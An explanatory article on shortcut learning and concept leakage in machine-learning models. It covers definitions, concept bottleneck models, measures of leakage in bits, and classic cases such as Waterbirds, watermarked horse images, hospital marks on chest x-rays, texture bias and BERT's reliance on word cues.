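# Shortcut learning and how it differs from concept leakage

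## What do "shortcut learning" and "concept leakage" mean?

Shortcut learning and concept leakage are two ways a machine-learning model can reach right answers by a route its developers did not intend. A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is about. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass under them will do well on most photographs of cows but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Concept leakage affects a narrower family of models, which first score an input on concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and then make a prediction from those scores. Leakage occurs when the score for "black wings" carries information about something other than black wings, and the final prediction can depend on that information.

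Several researchers who work on concept leakage describe it as a kind of shortcut learning, but at least one has warned against doing so. Judging between these views requires fairly exact definitions of both terms, which depend on how developers train and test a model.

### Training and testing

A model of the kind at issue is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a guess at a label y, such as the species of the bird in it. The developer collects N examples with known labels, picks a loss L (a number that grows as the guess departs from the label), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small:

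minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The standard name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation. Its formula contains only inputs and labels, so no term specifies which properties of a photograph should determine the answer.

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and the check is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from a different hospital or images that a researcher has edited. The i.i.d. test shows whether the model has picked up a regularity that holds throughout the data source, but not whether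 that regularity is the one the developer had in mind.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the field its usual account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. To introduce the idea, they trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures well when they kept this layout, but did no better than random guessing when they didn't. It had learned to use the object's position, whereas a person would have used its shape.

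Their taxonomy sorts decision rules into four nested sets. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' whenever the picture contains a white pixel", which fails because moons contain white pixels too. The second set contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit, which means that they depend on accidents of the particular training pictures and fail the i.i.d. test. The third set contains the rules that pass the i.i.d. test as well. The toy problem has at least three of these: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set contains only the intended solution, shape, which still works when the test data change. In this taxonomy, a shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test and fails an o.o.d. test.

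An o.o.d. test reveals only the shortcuts that fail on it. The pixel-counting rule fails on pictures with randomised object sizes, but the location rule would still work, so passing one such test is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut at all. Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on its architecture as well as its training data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in a picture.

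### Relevant features and spurious correlations

The nested-set scheme identifies a shortcut by how a rule performs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts in terms of the data's features, so that the definition also covers where shortcuts come from. A task maps a set of input features to a target. Some of these features are relevant (also called core features), meaning that someone solving the task as intended would use them. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

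Steinmann and colleagues use the running example of a model that must sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Only the bird's own characteristics are relevant, but the background correlates with the label because waterbirds spend more of their time near water. They call this correlation world-induced, since even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would contain it. Other correlations are sampling-induced, meaning that they come from the way the data was gathered. For example, every waterbird picture in a collection might happen to carry a photographer's signature while no landbird picture does, although the signature and the type of bird have no connection outside the dataset. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidents, but an attacker can also plant one by adding training images that pair a small coloured patch with a chosen label.

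Steinmann and colleagues argue that whether a correlation is spurious does not depend on its strength. They disagree with an earlier definition that tied spuriousness to features that do not predict the target, because a feature can predict the label perfectly in a given dataset and still be the wrong one to use.

This definition also distinguishes spurious correlations in the data from a model's reliance on them, which everyday usage tends to conflate. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a particular model ignores. However, reliance is harder to observe than a drop in accuracy, because one has to find out which features the model uses. The most direct way is to change the suspect feature and see what happens, which is again an o.o.d. test. The two accounts are compatible enough to combine into one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the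 training data but relies on a feature the task does not intend, and it fails when that feature's link to the label changes.

Both definitions depend on what is "intended", and neither derives that from the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. Steinmann and colleagues show that a different intention can reverse which feature is spurious. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage would be the spurious one. A model that used only plumage would then be taking the shortcut, even though the images and the network were the same.

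"Clever Hans" and "confounder" are related terms that often appear in this literature. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers use his name for a model that relies on an unintended cue, so it is a synonym for shortcut behaviour. "Confounder" is easier to misunderstand. In the study of causes, it means a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In the bird example, the animal's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so these characteristics are the confounder and the background is one of their effects. Many machine-learning papers nevertheless call the background the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues recommend using "confounder" only in its causal sense and saying "shortcut"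 otherwise.

### Models that predict through named concepts

It is hard to tell which features a standard network relies on, because its internal values aren't labelled. Concept-based models address this by tying some of those values to human-defined concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that most later work builds on. One of its two test cases is a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, annotated with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

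The model has two parts. A concept encoder g takes the photograph x and returns a value for each of the 112 attributes, and a label predictor f takes those values and returns a species. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the label predictor has access to the photograph only through the concept values, which are the bottleneck. For a photograph of a crow, the encoder might return 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "hooked beak". The concept representations are soft if the model passes these numbers on unchanged, and hard if it first rounds them to 1 and 0. Some later designs give each concept a vector of numbers, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes. Others add a side channel, which gives the label predictor information about the input outside the named concepts.

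The design is attractive because a person can correct its concept predictions. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is hooked replaces the 0.2 with a 1, and the label predictor recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Their experiments used the recorded annotations in place of a human expert. On the bird data, they corrected related attributes together, because someone who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. They also tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two of these concepts reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3.

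A developer can train the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept annotations and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept values. At test time the label predictor then receives the encoder's estimates, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the error on the label and the error on the concepts.

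Written out, the quantity that joint training minimises is

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where cᵢⱼ is the annotated value of concept j in example i, L_Y and L_C are the losses for the label and for a concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary network with no regard for the concepts. As λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

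The choice affected accuracy on the bird task. Independent and sequential models named the wrong species for about 24% of the test photographs, the joint model for 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concept training for 17.5%. Koh and colleagues point out that the joint model can modify its concepts to suit the task, and that it closes most of the gap to the ordinary network. Its concept values were wrong only about 3% of the time, no more often than those of the other two, so any adjustment it made to its concepts to help identify species did not show up in their accuracy.

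### Concept leakage, measured in bits

Concept leakage occurs when a model's representation of a concept contains information that the concept's true value does not. If the label predictor uses that information, its prediction no longer depends on the named concepts alone.

To say how much has leaked, researchers use mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty that a fair yes-or-no question settles. A coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among four equally likely species carries two, because two well-chosen questions identify the species. With H(Y) for the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | C) for what remains once the concept is known, the mutual information is

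I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

A made-up example with four equally common species illustrates leakage in these terms. Species A and B have black wings, and C and D do not. The true answer to "black wings?" narrows the candidates from four to two, so it carries one bit about the species. Suppose a soft encoder always returns 0.95 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. Every value rounds to the correct answer, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that receives the unrounded values can tell all four species apart. The encoder's output therefore carries two bits about the species, and the leakage is the one bit that the true concept doesn't carry.

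Suppose also that A and C have hooked beaks while B and D have straight ones. The true wing value then gives no information about the beak, since each wing type includes one hooked and one straight beak, but the encoder's wing value determines the beak completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) proposed a distinction between task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Task leakage occurs when the representation of a concept shares more information with the label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation contains extra information about another concept. The two kinds can overlap, since the single leaked bit in the four-species case is both.

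The example also shows what an incomplete set of concepts is. If "black wings" is the only annotated concept, the annotations lack one bit of information about the species that the photograph contains, and a model that used only the true concept would have to guess between two species. Adding "hooked beak" would make the set complete. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness normal in real datasets, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need.

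Published definitions of leakage differ on the baseline. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, count the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once the true concepts are known, I(Y; Ĉ | C), where Ĉ stands for the model's concept values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a formula of the same form but with the hard representation as the baseline. Both give one bit in the four-species case, because rounding recovers the true concepts. The choice matters for hard models, which cannot leak when measured against their own rounded values. Parisini and colleagues likewise hold that hard models are free of leakage by definition. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found experimentally that even rounded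 values can convey more than one would expect. The true-concept baseline is more useful because it allows for that finding. With real models, both quantities are estimates, since the representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions.

### A different thing called leakage

Newcomers often first meet the word "leakage" in a different sense. Data leakage is a mistake in preparing or evaluating a model that typically lets information about the test examples or their labels reach the inputs or the training process. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types. The most basic is testing a model on the data that trained it. Subtler types include duplicate records that appear in both the training and test sets, and input features that reveal the answer. One study they cite predicted whether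 patients had high blood pressure using inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. They found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, and the running list that accompanies their work, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

Data leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is, and the extra accuracy disappears once the researcher repairs the evaluation. Concept leakage can occur even when the training and test data are perfectly separated, and the accuracy it adds on an i.i.d. test is real. In the four-species case, the model does identify all four species in new photographs. But the leakage weakens the claim that the model reasons through the concepts it displays.

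Data leakage is, if anything, closer to shortcut learning. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a "spurious relationship" between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing, which resembles what Steinmann and colleagues call a sampling-induced correlation. Pneumonia detectors that failed on scans from unfamiliar hospitals are cited by Kapoor and Narayanan as an example of leakage through biased sampling, and by Geirhos and colleagues as an example of a shortcut.

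### One failure or two?

Makonnen and colleagues state that concept leakage is an instance of shortcut learning, while Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write more cautiously that it "can be seen as" one. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that conflating the two hides where shortcuts come from. The definitions alone do not settle whether leakage is a kind of shortcut learning, because a shortcut is a decision rule judged against the intended task, while leakage is a property of a representation judged against the true value of a concept.

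The encoder that returned 0.95 for one black-winged species and 0.80 for the other must have used something in the photograph to tell them apart. If it used the beak, the leaked information concerns a core feature of the task, stored under the wrong concept, and the model may still identify birds correctly in any setting. If it used the water behind the bird, the leaked information will mislead the label predictor as soon as the background changes. Both encoders meet the definition of leakage, but only the one that used the water clearly meets the definition of a shortcut.

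## Which well-known models relied on spurious features, and how was it found out?

The standard examples of shortcut learning come from a few papers published in 2018 and 2019. The models are now outdated, but later work on shortcuts still cites the cases and reuses the datasets. In each case, a model scored well on data like its training data, and researchers then changed the test so that the intended feature and some other feature no longer indicated the same answer. Some of these changes identify the other feature much more precisely than others, and the most famous example, the cow on the beach, is among the weakest evidence.

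In an older story, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, then discover that it has learned to detect something useless, such as the time of day the pictures were taken. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that investigates the story, concludes that it probably never happened, so the story does not belong with the evidence.

### Backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues had not trained the tagger and gave no accuracy figure for cows, so the photographs illustrate a problem but don't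 measure it. Geirhos and colleagues, in their 2020 survey of shortcuts, cite the example as showing that networks use grass to predict "cow", but three photographs are not enough to establish that.

The paper uses pictures from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one place to monitor animals. The background hardly changes between pictures, and each location has its own mix of species, so a model can improve its guess about the animal by recognising the place. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, and trained a standard image network on ten of those locations to sort the animals into 15 classes. They then tested it on pictures that the same ten cameras had taken on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations.

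The network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal and trained again, the error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, as would be expected if the background caused part of it. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera type, viewing angle and the scenery left inside the box could all contribute, and the experiment does not separate them. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model meant to recognise wildlife across geographic regions and evaluates it on these photographs and on pictures from the African savanna.

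A dataset called Waterbirds isolates the background much better, because its makers chose the background of every picture. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, started from the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues also used. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake or forest. The task was again to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land, which gives four groups of very unequal size:

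| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

Sagawa and colleagues report the 56 and the total of 4,795, and the other three counts follow approximately from the 95–5 split.

A standard image network with ordinary training classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This failure barely affects the average because the rare groups have so little weight. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training data, so getting 40% of such pictures wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

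The same network did far worse after a single pass through the training data instead of 300. Its average accuracy was still 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The model must have been following the background. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three to one, but a model that answered "landbird" too often for that reason would also have failed on waterbirds over water. Those make up 22% of the weighted average, so with an average of 93.8%, the model can have misclassified only a minority of them.

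Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern outside the artificial images of pasted birds, in ordinary photographs of celebrities that a network had to sort into blond and dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Researchers have to divide the test data by the suspect feature to compute worst-group accuracy, so it reveals only correlations that someone has already thought of.

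### Marks left by data collection

In the next case, nobody suspected the feature until a tool for explaining predictions revealed it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a model has to recognise 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse" and "car".

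To see what each classifier relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a model from its output f(x) for a picture, and divides that output among the d pixels (or other input features), so that their shares add up to the whole:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

A heatmap of the shares shows which parts of a picture contributed most. For horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's centred on the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains where the tags came from: the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

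A heatmap depends on how the method that produced it assigns credit, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits link the failure to a single feature, though they show changed decisions on individual pictures rather than a drop in accuracy across a new test set.

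Most horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier needed other ways to recognise a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the tag in upright pictures, and detecting the tag in wide pictures. A model can therefore rely on a core feature in some pictures and a spurious one in others.

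The same analysis showed that the neural network had come to use padding at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded rectangular pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding method, the network's output changed substantially. They had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

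Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that hospitals also leave marks on their chest x-rays. They trained and tested networks to detect signs of pneumonia, using 158,323 scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

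Even the 0.931 overstated how well the model recognised pneumonia. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would therefore get most comparisons right without any attention to the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that used only the hospital, and it scored 0.861 on the mixture.

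They also trained a separate network to identify where a scan came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical NIH scan were each enough to identify its source. In their survey, Geirhos and colleagues attribute this near-perfect identification to the pneumonia model itself. The result shows that the scans contained information about their source, but not whether the pneumonia model used it.

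The best evidence that the model relied on a spurious feature comes from another experiment. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two sources varied. They trained a new model on each set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC on Indiana scans |
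|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis, and the model did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from its own sources. As the rates moved apart, it did better on scans from its own sources and worse on those from Indiana. General trouble with unfamiliar scanners would not explain this pattern, since the scanners were the same in every row.

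The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Models trained on a single source did not do significantly worse on the Indiana data than on data from their own source, although each did worse on the other large source. A model trained at only one hospital can still learn a shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common in the inpatient wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

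### Texture instead of shape

The texture of an animal's skin is harder to call a shortcut than grass or a source tag because, unlike them, it has something to do with what the animal is. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of test pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object categories. Many researchers believed that such networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes.

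Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested that belief with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. They made the pictures by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four networks and a group of people then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50's answers matched shape 22.1% of the time and texture 77.9%. The other three networks also favoured texture, from 57.1% of the time for AlexNet, the oldest, to 82.8% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. However, the researchers used only originals that all four networks had classified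 correctly, so the networks could recognise both the cat and the elephant in the unaltered pictures.

They also made a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the category. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of these pictures. The same architecture reached 79.0% when they trained it on such pictures from the start, so the pictures still contained enough information to identify most objects. That network based 81% of its answers to the conflicting pictures on shape. Much of the original ImageNet could be solved without shape, since a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of an animal, reached 70.0% on it. The same network reached only 10.0% on the painted version.

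These results establish that the networks relied on texture. As with plumage and background, whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. It does if the task is to recognise objects as people do. In their 2020 survey, Geirhos and colleagues accept that texture is an important attribute of an object, but consider it a mistake to define an object by texture alone.

### Word cues in language tests

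The two best-known language cases involved BERT, the state-of-the-art language model in 2018 and 2019. In the first, the task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). After training on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, BERT classified 84% of the test pairs correctly.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models reached such scores with a crude rule that a hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. The rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 examples in the MNLI training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. They then generated 30,000 new pairs from templates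 to test this rule and two narrower versions, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit of it. Each of the three rules gave the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

Where the rules gave the right answer, BERT was correct at least 95% of the time. Where the rules gave the wrong answer, it was correct for 16% of the pairs testing word overlap, 4% of those testing runs of words, and 16% of those testing grammatical units. Guessing between "follows" and "does not follow" would have given 50%. When the only change was that the subject and object had swapped places, BERT got every pair wrong. Three older models did no better overall, and two of them scored close to zero throughout.

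To check whether BERT scored low simply because the new sentences were hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of them to crowd workers, who answered 76% correctly. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the rules pointed to the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%). The sentences were harder than those in MNLI, but people's mistakes, unlike BERT's, did not follow the rules. BERT was also able to learn the distinction, since it answered practically all of the test pairs correctly after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to its training data.

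In the second case, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the argument work. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this surprising because the items require world knowledge that BERT had not been given.

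Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest was "not". In 64% of items it appears in just one of the two assumptions, and choosing the assumption that contains it is right in 61% of those items. To test how well a model could do using such cues, they trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim and reason needed to choose between them. Its best run still scored 71%.

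Niven and Kao neutralised these cues without deleting any words. Negating the claim in this task makes the wrong assumption the right one, so they added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. Each word in the assumptions then appeared in right answers exactly as often as in wrong ones. BERT's best run on the new test set scored 53% and its median run about 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about BERT trained on this dataset, which had only 1,210 training examples, but the result does not show what BERT could have learned from more or better-balanced data.

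### From a lower score to a named feature

All of these models had good i.i.d. scores, and their reliance on an unintended feature showed only when researchers changed the test or, with Waterbirds, scored each group separately. Testing a model at new camera locations or a new hospital changes many things at once, so a lower score shows that the model depended on something local but not what it was. Pasting a tag onto a car or mirroring the claims of an argument changes one thing, so researchers can attribute the failure to it. But they need to have a feature in mind before they can alter it, which is why the heatmaps mattered in the horse case.

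None of these figures comes from a current system. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets would still leave opportunities for shortcuts, because even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases. Their argument is about data, so the only way to find out whether a current model uses a particular shortcut is to test that model on data where the shortcut feature has been changed.

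None of the models contained named concepts. The Waterbirds network, for example, could rely on the water behind a bird even though it had no concept representation for that information to leak into.

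## Why does ordinary training produce shortcuts, and what reduces them?

Sometimes the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, and then any method that minimises error will use it, whether or not it involves a neural network. The failures on Waterbirds need a further explanation, because the bird always determines the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time.

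### When the spurious feature predicts better

Suppose that a label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and that a model sees only two features, each of which is also +1 or −1. The core feature c equals the label 90% of the time, and the spurious feature s equals it 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so an error in one says nothing about the other. That leaves four cases:

| | Spurious feature right | Spurious feature wrong |
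|---|---|---|
| Core feature right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Core feature wrong | 9.5% | 0.5% |

When the two features agree, the best answer is the one they share. They disagree in 14% of cases, and the spurious feature, s, is right in most of these (9.5% of all cases). The best possible classifier therefore always predicts s. No other rule based on these two features can beat its 95% accuracy on an i.i.d. test. If the correlation reverses, so that s equals the label only 5% of the time, the same classifier scores 5%, while a classifier that used only the core feature would still score 90%.

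This failure belongs to statistical learning in general, in the sense that it does not depend on a network, gradient descent or a shortage of data. Logistic regression would fail in the same way, and so would a table that recorded the most common label for each combination of features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the same reason more broadly: models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

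Bayes' rule shows how much each feature should count. Its weight is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the spurious feature and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the core one. The best classifier answers with the sign of

2.94 s + 2.20 c

Adding a second core feature, also 90% reliable and independent of the others given the label, would raise accuracy on the i.i.d. test to 98.1% and accuracy after the reversal from 5% to 81.9%. Together the two core features have a weight of 4.39, enough to outweigh the spurious feature when both point to the opposite label. Better core information can therefore prevent much of the loss of accuracy even if the spurious correlation stays in the data.

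### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Networks also use spurious features when this calculation implies they shouldn't. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, traced this to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the axis.

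One dataset from Shah and colleagues has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. Separating the classes takes one cut on the first coordinate and four cuts on any of the other 49. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates across examples, breaking their link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex coordinates at once had no effect. The network could have learned the complex coordinates, since ordinary training picks up such five-band patterns quickly when nothing simpler is available. Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks, likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

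In another version, the researchers added noise to the simple coordinate, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while the complex ones still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone. Unlike in the two-feature example, the shortcut here lowers accuracy even on an i.i.d. test. Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples.

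Shah and colleagues built these datasets to make the effect visible, and they only conjecture that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define one and show the bias in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can worsen performance on groups that are harder for the model to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

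### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also be easy to use because it is large. A background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does, though it is not obviously simpler. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

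Their experiments vary the two independently. Each example starts from a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, and a feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its value matches the label. The network does not receive these values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

where w_c and w_s are fixed random directions and the factors α set how strongly each feature appears. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive. In further experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers first.

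Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier should use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed the statistically optimal classifier for each dataset and measured shortcut bias as

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

This subtracts the reliance that the two-feature example explains and leaves whatever the network and its training add.

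When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, this bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

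The result also held for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the other, the network relied on it more even if its colour predicted the label less reliably.

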